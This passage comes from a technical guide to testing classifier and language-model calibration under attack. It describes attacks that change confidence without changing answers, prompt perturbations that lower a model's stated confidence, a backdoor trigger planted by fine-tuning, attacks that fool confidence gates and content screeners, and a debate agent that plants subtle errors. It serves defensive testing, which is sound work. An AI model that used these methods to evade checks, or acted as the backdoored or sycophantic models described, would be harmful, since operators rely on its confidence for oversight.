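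Reasoning may explain much of the problem. Once a model has written several paragraphs concluding that a prompt is unsafe, the next token will almost certainly be "unsafe", even if the argument was weak. The token's probability then measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, which may be wrong. The team generated 64 answers per question from the original models and found no well-calibrated ones that training could have reinforced. A tester who uses token probabilities from a reasoning model should therefore check their distribution first. If nearly all are above 0.99, they are of little use for choosing which cases to refer, whatever the ECE.

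One remedy is to have the model state a confidence *q* and to make the reward depend on it. A simple version subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score:

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence gets an average reward of 0.20. Stating 60% gets it 0.36, the highest average possible for that answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this kind of reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) object that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull the model in conflicting directions, so they separate the two objectives. They report that this matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and gave the best calibration of the methods they compared.

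Training is also harder when a model nearly always states the same high confidence, because it rarely produces other values and so never learns that a lower one would earn more reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning to state a wider range of values, based on its own repeated answers. This improved calibration on 16 benchmarks with several kinds of reinforcement learning.

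Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so they have to work with its answers. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more elaborate methods beat asking the same question ten times. The study used four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with three datasets and three calibration measures, for a total of 36 comparisons. Stated confidence was significantly better than repetition in none of them. Paraphrasing the question each time was better in three and worse in three.

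This result may be consistent with Goloburda's, even though stated confidence did better than agreement on clear questions there. Goloburda's score measures only whether right answers rank above wrong ones, and a model can rank its answers well while stating too much confidence in all of them. The two teams also tested different models. Repeated sampling is the sensible default for a tester who sees only a reasoning model's answers, and another method should replace it only if it does better on the tester's own questions.

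Dai and colleagues tested 16 current models on cases where the true probability was known. This is a stricter check than real loans allow, because a real loan shows only whether the applicant repaid. The models read short memos about simulated companies, papers under review and reports by an AI worker, along with 25 examples with known outcomes. Each model was scored on how far its probability was from the true one, with zero for a perfect estimate and 0.22 for stating 80% when the truth is 50%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on credit risk and on the AI worker's reports, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on peer review.

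Adding 50 examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average distance from the truth in peer review from 0.20 to 0.41, although examples improved its estimates of credit risk. The memos come from fixed templates, so results may differ on real documents. A prompt change that looks like an improvement can damage calibration, so testers should measure calibration with exactly the instructions and examples that the deployed system will use.

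## Attacking a classifier's confidence while its answers stay the same

An ordinary attack tries to change a classifier's answer, and any change in confidence is a side effect. Such an attack can make calibration look very poor even if confidence stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 90 right. If an attack makes 50 of the right answers wrong and leaves every confidence at 90%, accuracy drops to 40% and the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.50.

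A calibration attack changes a classifier's confidence without changing any of its answers, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy will not detect it. The attack can still cause harm wherever software compares confidence with a threshold, as the lender's system does.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced the first attack aimed at confidence alone, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) also credits Galil and El-Yaniv with it. The attack changes each pixel in the direction that lowers the model's confidence if its answer is right, or raises it if the answer is wrong. If this changes the answer, the attack tries a smaller step, and if no step keeps the answer the same, it returns the original image. An attacker without access to the model's internals can compute the directions on a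 group of substitute models and query the real one only for its answer.

In one demonstration, an attack made the image classifier EfficientNet more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that a real tank was a tank. Under the strongest attack tested, about 20% of the classifier's most confident answers were wrong. The attack also worked on confidence scores averaged across several networks, which are usually more reliable.

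Such attacks need smaller changes than ordinary ones because they don't have to push the input across the boundary between two answers. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant who will default a 75% chance of repaying. Its answer is already wrong, but at that confidence the application goes to staff. To reach the 90% threshold, an attacker has to raise the log-odds from 1.1 to 2.2. If the model gave the applicant a 40% chance, the attacker would have to raise the log-odds from −0.4 to 2.2, an increase more than twice as large.

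### The objective and its four forms

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, describe four forms of the attack. Let $k$ be the model's answer to the original input $x$, and $p_k(x')$ the probability it gives that answer on the altered input $x'$. An underconfidence attack minimises the lead over the closest rival, and an overconfidence attack minimises the distance from certainty:

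$$\min_{x'}\;\Big[p_k(x')-\max_{j\neq k}p_j(x')\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{x'}\;\big[1-p_k(x')\big]$$

Both have to keep $k$ as the answer and stay within the perturbation budget. The other two forms combine them:

| Form | What it does to confidence | Needs the correct labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Lowers it on every input | No |
| Overconfidence | Raises it on every input | No |
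| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it on right answers and raises it on wrong ones | Yes |
| Random confidence | Moves it towards a random target for each input | No |

Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that their attack is harder to run on a large scale because it needs correct labels. This requirement is less of an obstacle in lending, because an applicant who plans to default knows that "will repay" is the wrong answer. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* describes the random form as less effective but stealthier, since the confidences it produces look more natural.

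### Results on image classifiers

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Caltech-101 (objects in 101 classes), and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They trained each model three times and attacked 500 test images per dataset.

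Their main attack was a version of Square Attack, with a budget of 0.05 per pixel (nearly 13/255) and at most 1,000 iterations. Square Attack normally starts with stripes, which they removed because stripes tend to change the classifier's answer. The search kept a new square only if it improved the objective and left the answer unchanged. The table gives the ECE before and after each form of attack.

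| Attack | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Caltech-101 | ResNet, GTSRB | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ViT, Caltech-101 | ViT, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.064 | 0.137 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.361 | 0.396 | 0.572 | 0.426 | 0.459 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.616 | 0.415 | 0.519 |
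| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.344 | 0.399 | 0.549 | 0.364 | 0.454 |

The maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.052 to 0.606, while accuracy stayed at 0.881. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) error, which uses no bins, rose from 0.035 to 0.497, so binning did not cause the increase. The attack averaged 73 queries per image, far fewer than the 1,000 quotes in the lender's threat model, but it also needs the model's probabilities, which the lender doesn't return.

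Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started near 90% confidence, lowering ResNet's confidence by ten points took about 9 queries, and raising it by ten took about 37. For ViT, the figures were 20 and 884. A likely reason is that the same change in probability requires a larger change in log-odds as the probability nears 1. Going from 90% to 80% changes the log-odds by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes them by 2.4.

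A white-box version based on projected gradient descent did less damage on CIFAR-100, raising ResNet's ECE to 0.187 under maximum miscalibration. The team explains that the most effective steps tended to change the answer, so the attack had to discard much of each update. The attack also ran for only ten steps, so this result does not reliably show how much damage an attacker with the weights could do.

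### The theoretical ceiling

The highest possible ECE is easy to derive. Let *q* be the accuracy and *K* the number of classes. A perfect attack would raise every wrong answer to 100% confidence. These answers are a share 1 − *q* of the total, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy of zero would be 1. The attack would also lower every right answer to 1/*K*, the lowest confidence the top class can have. The gap for those would be 1 − 1/*K*. Weighting the two gaps by their shares gives

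$$q\left(1-\frac1K\right)+(1-q)\cdot 1 \;=\; 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

For ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ceiling is 1 − 0.881/100, or about 0.991. It is much lower for a model with two classes, whose confidence can't fall below 50%. If such a model had an accuracy of 87%, its ceiling would be 0.565.

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.606 and the ceiling of 0.991 to the limited number of iterations, but they also report that ECE starts to level off at about 500 iterations. The attack's objective is a better explanation. It measures only the top class's lead over the second most likely class, and the search stops when that lead falls below 0.01. Two classes could then have probabilities of 0.44 and 0.43, with the other 98 sharing the rest. Reaching the ceiling would require all 100 classes to be almost tied at 1%.

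The reported averages fit this explanation. Average confidence after the attack was 0.502. If all the wrong answers had reached full confidence, the right ones would have averaged about 0.43 and the ECE would have been 0.62, close to the measured value.

### Attacks that lower the calibration error

The overconfidence attack reduced ECE in four of the six combinations of model and collection. For ResNet on Caltech-101, it fell from 0.035 to 0.028, which looks like an improvement. Before the attack, the model was 96.6% accurate with an average confidence of 93.6%, so it was underconfident by 3.0 points. The attack raised the average confidence to 99.2%, which made the model overconfident by 2.6 points. ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction, so it fell slightly.

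The model's confidence had become much less useful for deciding which answers to check. Its average confidence was 99.2%, which is 0.8 points short of certainty. Any answer below 90% is more than ten points short, so fewer than 8% of the answers can be that low. A system that accepts answers with at least 90% confidence would therefore accept nearly all of them, probably including many of the wrong ones.

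Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme case in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The attack budget was 2/255, less than a sixth of the budget in the previous experiments. Their four attacks raise or lower the probability of either the correct class or the model's answer, without changing the answer. They calculated ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

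| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lower the probability of the correct class | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Lower the probability of the model's answer | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raise the probability of the correct class | 1.06% | 7.36% |
| Raise the probability of the model's answer | 23.72% | 0.91% |

The overconfidence attack in the last row reduced the adversarially trained network's ECE from 9.03% to 0.91%, which would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only ECE. ECE alone therefore can't show whether an attack has taken place.

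Adversarial training protected calibration here. The worst of the four attacks raised the adversarially trained network's ECE to 13.54%, compared with 47.23% for the ordinary network. But the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated to begin with, and on CIFAR-10 this outweighed the protection. With a budget of 8/255, the worst attack raised the ordinary network's ECE from 3.06% to 18.79%, while the adversarially trained network's ECE was 20.69% before any attack.

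These figures also aren't proven worst cases. When Emde and colleagues increased the ImageNet budget to 3/255, the attack that had produced 47.23% reached only 46.92%, so it had not found the worst case at the larger budget. The attacks optimise the probability for each image rather than ECE, so an attack aimed directly at ECE might raise it further.

### Graph networks

Calibration attacks also work on graph neural networks, which classify each item in a network partly by its connections. In fraud detection, the items could be bank accounts connected by payments. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fraudster might send money to trusted accounts to make a detector more confident that the fraudster is legitimate. Connections to a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts could instead lower a fraud score from 99% to 60%, which might be too low to trigger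 automatic action.

The attacker sees the model's gradients but can change only the connections of the account under attack. A connection either exists or doesn't, so the attacker can't make a tiny change, and a single new connection may flip the answer. The attack therefore ranks connections lower if they are likely to flip the answer, and tries to restore the original answer if it does change. It also explores several altered networks at once. To lower confidence, it pushes all classes towards equal probability instead of just closing the gap between the top two.

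They tested it on several public datasets, including PubMed, a network of medical papers linked by citations. With temperature scaling, the model's ECE on PubMed was 0.055 before the attack. A simple adaptation of the earlier underconfidence attack raised it to 0.074, and the full method raised it to 0.135. Under the overconfidence attack, ECE fell in 6 of 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method, so a lower ECE can be misleading here, as it can with images.

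In a separate comparison, changing connections at random lowered confidence by 0.24 on average, while the full attack lowered it by 0.36. Much of the drop may therefore come from the model's sensitivity to any change in its connections, so testers should include random changes as a control.

### Detection and defences

Detectors of adversarial inputs often miss calibration attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, one that checks an image's frequency spectrum for traces of an attack recognised the ordinary Square Attack with 98% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% for the maximum miscalibration attack and to 50.5%, no better than chance, for the overconfidence attack. However, the same detector recognised the white-box version of the maximum miscalibration attack on traffic signs with 99.9% accuracy.

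The team also compared defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results on CIFAR-100. The first six rows are for ResNet-50, and the last is for a different network.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
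| AAA, which distorts the scores to mislead query attacks | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| A highly ranked model from RobustBench | 69.0% | 0.137 | 0.248 |

Temperature scaling made the model better calibrated on ordinary images but gave no protection against the attacks. Training on calibration attacks worked less well than ordinary adversarial training, though it reduced accuracy less. The RobustBench model changed least under attack, but it started out badly calibrated and got almost a third of ordinary images wrong.

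Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues proposed, did best overall. It squeezes all confidences into roughly the top fifth or quarter of the scale. This lowers ECE because an accurate model's average confidence should be high, but it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. If an attack has lifted wrong answers above right ones, they stay there, and the system gets no better at choosing which cases to refer. The lender would also need a new threshold. If the method mapped the range from 0 to 1 onto the range from 0.8 to 1, a confidence of 0.5, the lowest a two-class model can give, would become 0.9, and the system would never refer a case under the old threshold.

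AAA has a different weakness. It misleads attackers who follow the reported scores, but an attacker who computes gradients on a substitute model doesn't need those scores. The comparison doesn't include attacks adapted to each defence, which could do more damage than the post-attack figures show.

Averaging several models doesn't fully protect them either. In one test, images from underconfidence attacks on a ViT were given to the average of that ViT and a ResNet. With the gradient-based attack, ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048, but average confidence fell from 92% to 64%. Accuracy must also have fallen to about 64%, because the KS error was just 0.014 and is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The images had therefore changed many of the combined system's answers, even though they left the ViT's own answers unchanged.

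DCGC, which gives more weight to informative connections, was the most robust of the methods that Dang and colleagues tested on graphs. On PubMed, the full underconfidence attack raised DCGC's ECE from 0.055 to 0.065 and temperature scaling's from 0.055 to 0.135. An attack designed with the reweighting in mind might be more effective against DCGC.

Several teams have shown that attacks can change a classifier's confidence substantially without changing its answers. There is much less evidence that particular defences work, and the best result on images comes from the team that invented that defence. All these experiments used research models and public datasets. None tested an attack on a credit model that uses tabular data, or on a deployed system with its own query limits and input checks.

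### What the lender would lose

The lender's model decides 6,000 of 10,000 applications automatically and gets 5,700 of them right. It refers the other 4,000, and we suppose its answers would be right for 3,000 of them. Suppose also that its average confidence is 95% on the applications it decides and 75% on those it refers. Its confidence then matches its accuracy in each group, so it is perfectly calibrated when the two groups serve as bins. Its overall accuracy is 87%.

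In an underconfidence attack, a hostile broker alters applications before passing them on. This lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 75% on 1,500 applications that it would have decided automatically, 1,425 of them correctly. In an overconfidence attack, the model already wrongly expects 300 applicants to repay, and they raise its confidence in that prediction from 75% to 95%.

| | No attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence |
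|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Applications sent to staff | 4,000 | 5,500 | 3,700 |
| Wrong automatic decisions | 300 of 6,000 (5.0%) | 225 of 4,500 (5.0%) | 600 of 6,300 (9.5%) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.030 | 0.051 |

The underconfidence attack sends staff 1,000 more cases than the 4,500 they can handle. Moving just over 500 cases, about one in twelve of the automatic decisions, would have been enough to overload them. The error rate above the threshold doesn't change, so a lender that watched only this rate would see nothing wrong.

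The overconfidence attack removes human review from decisions that needed it. Wrong grants rise from 250 of 5,000 to 550 of 5,300, or 10.4%, well above the lender's 7% limit. If staff would have caught 200 of the 300 extra defaulters, the attack costs the lender €1.2 million at €6,000 per bad loan. The number of referrals also falls, which a manager might mistake for an improvement.

Neither ECE would seem unusual, since an ordinary network can have an ECE of 0.05 without any attack. An attacker who moved every confidence to exactly 87% would leave ECE at zero while sending all 10,000 applications to staff. Emde and colleagues point out that some attackers may want the damage to be noticed. If the lender takes its model offline whenever calibration looks abnormal, an attacker can shut the system down by visibly disrupting its calibration.

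### A test protocol

1. **Fix the system and record a baseline.** The tester should use the deployed threshold, temperature and input processing, and keep them the same throughout. The baseline should include random changes of the same size as the attacks.

2. **Attack in both directions.** The lender should run the underconfidence attack on applications it would decide automatically and the overconfidence attack on those it would refer. The target is the threshold, because lowering a confidence from 95% to 89% does as much damage as lowering it to 50%. Maximum miscalibration on the whole test set shows how bad things could get, and the random form tests whether monitoring would notice. For an applicant who can misstate only five fields, the tester can score all 5,000 versions of an application and take the highest and lowest confidence among those with the same answer.

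3. **Report several measures before and after each attack.** Accuracy should not change. Average confidence minus accuracy shows the direction of the error, which ECE hides. The share of cases sent to staff reveals an underconfidence attack, and the error rate above the threshold reveals an overconfidence attack. The lender should calculate that error rate separately for grants and refusals. ECE, with the same bins each time, and the Brier score complete the list.

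4. **Compare answers one by one.** Equal accuracy is not enough, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The tester should save each altered input in the format the system receives and run it through the complete system again. Underconfidence attacks leave the top two classes almost tied, so even rounding a pixel can change the answer. If it does, the tester should go back to a smaller change or the original input, and count the changed answer as a success for an ordinary attack.

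5. **Check the attack before trusting a good result.** The tester should increase the budget and the number of steps, and compare white-box with black-box attacks on the same inputs. If the system has a defence, at least one attack has to be designed around it.

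## Attacking the confidence of language models

The test protocol for classifiers changes the confidence while keeping the answer fixed. This is much harder with a language model, because it generates both its answer and its stated confidence as text from the whole prompt, so changing one word of the prompt can alter both.

The answer and the confidence are also less closely linked in a language model than in a classifier. If a two-class classifier's confidence in its answer falls below 50%, the answer changes. A language model can write that it is 20% sure and keep its answer, or change its answer and still write "90% sure". A tester who discarded every question where the answer changed might miss most of the damage, so testers have to record both the answer and the confidence for each question.

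### Keeping the meaning the same

As with degraded inputs, the tester has to check that an altered question still has the same correct answer. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) automated this check by using a separate model to turn the original and altered questions into lists of numbers, then rejecting any change that took the similarity of the two lists below 80%. This is quick but weak, because adding "not" to a long question can reverse the correct answer while barely changing the wording. One of their attacks deletes words, so some of the tested model's new answers may have been correct for the altered questions.

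A safer method is to have people answer the altered question without seeing the original, and to keep it only if their answer matches the original question's answer. Attacking the standing instructions instead leaves the question unchanged, but a sentence that urges caution is in effect a request for lower confidence, and a model that complies may just be following instructions. The tester has to decide in advance whether such sentences count as attacks.

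### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, using 200 questions from each of three sets: medical entrance exams, common misconceptions, and true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. They asked for confidence in four ways: directly with the answer, after step-by-step reasoning, for each step as well as the final answer, and as an average over three replies. They designed every attack to lower the models' confidence.

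One group of attacks adds typing errors to the question or replaces, swaps or deletes words, and keeps the changes that lower the model's stated confidence. The version that mixes synonyms, swaps and deletions lowered average confidence by 7.6 points across all settings and changed 42% of the answers that had been correct. Another group searches for text that lowers confidence on many questions when added to the standing instructions. The table gives averages over the three question sets and four ways of asking.

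| Text added to the instructions | Llama-3-8B: drop in confidence | Llama-3-8B: correct answers changed | GPT-3.5: drop in confidence | GPT-3.5: correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random words about confidence | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 0.8 points | 5.9% |
| 20 words found by search | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 1.6 points | 6.9% |
| Natural-sounding text found by search | 3.4 points | 7.2% | 6.7 points | 6.5% |

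Random words alone changed 45% of Llama's correct answers, so we can't attribute most of the changes in the second row to the search. The search does explain the fall in confidence. The natural-sounding text comes closest to a calibration attack, since it lowered confidence while changing few answers.

The paper's headline figures come from the worst individual settings, where attacks cut average confidence by up to 30% and changed up to 100% of correct answers. In one of these settings, typing errors changed every correct answer that Llama-3-8B gave to the misconception questions after step-by-step reasoning. The published percentages imply there were only seven such answers out of 200, compared with 126 when the model answered directly. A gap that large suggests a fault in how the software read the answers.

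The direct answers are better evidence. The model began with 63% accuracy and an average confidence of 87.1%, so it was overconfident by 24 points. Typing errors changed 92 of its 126 correct answers and 66 of its 74 wrong ones, and average confidence fell to 80.8%. Accuracy would be 50% if all 66 became correct, so the model was overconfident by at least 31 points. Obadinma and Zhu report notable underconfidence after their attacks, but in this setting an attack on confidence made overconfidence worse, because accuracy fell more than confidence did.

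For the same reason, stable confidence isn't always a good sign. On film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers, stated confidence fell by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu count this as robustness, but calibrated confidence should fall when accuracy does. They also removed words from questions one at a time, and average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value even with most of the question gone. A tester can repeat this with little effort, and a model that stays confident without a question has a problem even when nobody is attacking it.

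Most of the defences tested didn't help. Rewording the prompt or changing it at random did little to reduce the attack's effect, and it disturbed the model's confidence on unattacked prompts. With Llama-3-8B, random changes altered the stated confidence on at least 71% of unattacked prompts in every setting. Filters for suspicious text usually missed most of the attacks.

Checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o gave similar results, with average drops of 4 to 7 points and 13% to 27% of correct answers changed. All four models are old, and there seems to be no published attack of this kind on a leading 2026 model. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems, although the method is easy to reuse.

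Attackers who want to change a model's answer can also use its stated confidence as a guide. The lender's scoring system returns no probabilities, partly to prevent this. But if the lender's language-model assistant writes "I am 85% sure" in replies to applicants, they can see which changes bring them closer to the answer they want.

### Attacks on token probabilities and internal signals

An earlier paper, *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024), attacked the probabilities of answer tokens by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input. The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They trained the models to respond to the trigger by making the probabilities of all the options more equal while still ranking the same option first. One trigger replaced "Answer:" with "The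 answer is".

The simplest trigger, a short inserted phrase, succeeded on 100% of questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. But Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success, so these rates don't show how far confidence fell. The attacker also has to supply or alter the model's weights. An ordinary calibration test would probably miss the backdoor because its questions wouldn't contain the trigger. An operator who downloads a fine-tuned model should therefore check who trained it.

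Models that take images as input allow a stricter test, because an attacker can change the pixels slightly without changing the question. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The attacker had access to the models' internals and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The team rejected any altered image that changed even one character of the answer.

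They paired each correct answer with each wrong one and measured how often the correct answer had higher confidence, which would be 50% by chance. They tested seven confidence signals, including token probabilities and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. Before the attack, the median signal ranked 72% to 83% of pairs correctly, depending on the model and question set. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, this fell to 9% or less, so the wrong answer nearly always had higher confidence.

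A real attacker may not know which answers are correct, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker who lowers high confidences and raises low ones. For the two signals they could test fairly this way, the share of correctly ranked pairs fell to between 26% and 46%, still worse than chance.

The researchers also tested a gate that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under the stronger attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. Checking answers with a separate model helped only while the attacker had no access to that model. The check became less reliable when the attacker could query the model, and its reliability collapsed when the attacker had the model's gradients. The main results don't cover a model's stated confidence or the agreement among its repeated answers, and the attack requires a kind of access to the model that outsiders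 don't have with commercial models.

### Models that screen content

A language model that screens messages for harmful content is closer to an ordinary classifier, because it chooses between labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". A tester can therefore use its token probabilities. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of nine such models on 12 datasets. The models tended to be overconfident. Their calibration was poor on jailbreak prompts and varied with which model had written the reply being screened. Temperature scaling helped, as did correcting for the model's general bias towards one label, a method that needs no labelled examples.

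Jailbreak prompts are adversarial, but they usually aim to get harmful content through, and any damage to calibration is a side effect. An attack aimed at the model's confidence might damage calibration more. The tester should report "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately, because overconfidence has different consequences in each. If a screener labels a harmful prompt "safe" at 60% confidence, the operator can send it to a person for review, but at 99% it will probably go straight through. If the screener is overconfident when it labels harmless prompts "unsafe", it blocks honest users without review.

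### Pressure without a technical attack

Ordinary conversation can also change a model's confidence. A user may object to a correct answer by mistake or to manipulate the model, and the same test covers both cases. The tester asks a question, objects in the same words whether the answer was right or wrong, and records the new answer and confidence. A neutral request to check again serves as a control, since some answers change on a second attempt even without an objection.

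Lowering confidence after an objection can be reasonable. Real users may object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, which would make their objections useful evidence. A tester who objects to every answer provides no such evidence, but the model's input doesn't show this. The clearest failure is when a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one and then states high confidence in it.

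A false statement in a document is adversarial if somebody planted it, but it may just be out of date. In the tests described earlier, misleading medical text overturned more than a third of even the stronger models' correct answers. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) cites an experiment by Sakib and colleagues in which small open models accepted false claims more often when the claims began with a phrase like "As we know" than with "I guess". The experiment measured whether the models accepted the claims, so it doesn't show how the wording affected calibration. To test that, a tester can place the same false claim in a retrieved document with each wording and record the model's confidence as well as its answers.

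Training can reward a model for agreeing with wrong answers even when no attacker is involved. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers and a bonus for confident language. Despite the title, calibration barely changed. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). After a standard recalibration, the model trained to agree had a lower ECE than the original model (0.042 compared with 0.060).

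This doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless. The training was short, and Sahoo notes that the model had often corrected the planted errors before training began. The test questions also contained no user opinion to agree with, so they could measure only a general change in calibration. A better test would include each question with and without a user's wrong suggestion.

### Uncertainty that survived an attack

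Evidence also suggests that uncertainty can remain useful when part of a system is hostile. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents debate each question for five rounds and then vote. In one experiment, they made one agent introduce subtle errors. They measured uncertainty by how often agents changed their answers, how much they disagreed and how divided the final result was. Accuracy was much higher on the half of cases with the lowest uncertainty than on the full set, and it reached 100% in some tests.

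This measure comes from the agents' behaviour, so an attacker can't change it simply by making one agent write a different number. If one agent out of five disagrees with the rest, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, which gives a visible warning. But if the hostile agent persuades the other four, disagreement falls to zero and the wrong answer looks certain. The hostile agent in the experiment tried to cause errors but didn't also try to keep uncertainty low. Tang and colleagues therefore show that the measure still worked under this attack, but an adaptive attacker might defeat it.

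### Testing the lender's assistant

Suppose the lender's assistant checks whether a payslip supports an applicant's stated income. It verifies the income automatically if its confidence in its answer is at least 90%, and otherwise refers the case to staff. The attacker may add text to the payslip but can't change its figures, so the correct answer stays the same and nobody has to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

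The tester runs the same 1,000 payslips twice unaltered, once with irrelevant text added and once with the attacker's text added. The second unaltered run and the run with irrelevant text are controls. The results below are invented.

| | Unaltered | Unaltered again | Irrelevant text | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Answers changed from the first run | – | 20 | 50 | 140 |
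| Average stated confidence | 92% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Wrong answers at 90% confidence or more | 28 of 700 (4.0%) | 28 of 700 (4.0%) | 34 of 680 (5.0%) | 92 of 690 (13.3%) |

The attack more than triples the error rate above the threshold. Average confidence hardly changes, and nearly the same number of cases go to staff, so monitoring only these two measures would not reveal the attack.

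The tester should then split the 92 errors by whether the answer changed. If the attack turned 60 correct answers into wrong ones and the other 32 were already wrong, most of the damage came from changed answers. The unaltered run already had 28 confident errors, so the attack added few by raising confidence alone. Better calibration on unaltered payslips would then help little, and the lender should first stop the added text from changing the assistant's answers.

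The comparison should be repeated, with a separately designed attack, for each source of confidence the lender could use, such as token probabilities or agreement among ten repeated answers. An attack that changes the confidence number the assistant writes may not affect agreement, so using only that attack to test every source would make agreement look safer than it is. As with classifiers, the attacks should try both to raise and to lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu only lowered it, but an applicant with a false payslip would want to raise it.

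## Proving a worst-case bound

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated distance of the input can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The lender's test scored 5,000 versions of an application, but an income between two of the tested values might still get a bad loan approved. A proof covering the whole range of incomes would rule this out.

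### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a classifier of any size and design, because it uses only the classifier's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a distance it can guarantee. The method builds a new "smoothed" classifier around the original one, and the certificate applies only to the new one:

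1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on all the copies. The class it gives most often is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Use the counts to calculate a lower bound, *p*, on the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy this class.
4. If *p* is above 0.5, calculate the certified radius:

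$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share *p* into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of the distribution lies. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change within the radius *R*, measured as straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input).

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, and *p* is 0.95. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645 and the radius is 0.82. The formula assumes that the runner-up class gets all the remaining probability. If the tester can show that the runner-up gets at most 1%, a more general version of the formula raises the radius to 0.99.

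Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most copies keep their class. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier that would lose the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In the example, this classifier would still give the original class to 80% of the copies after a move of 0.4, and to exactly half after a move of 0.82. Any other classifier with the same *p* would keep at least as many. They also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

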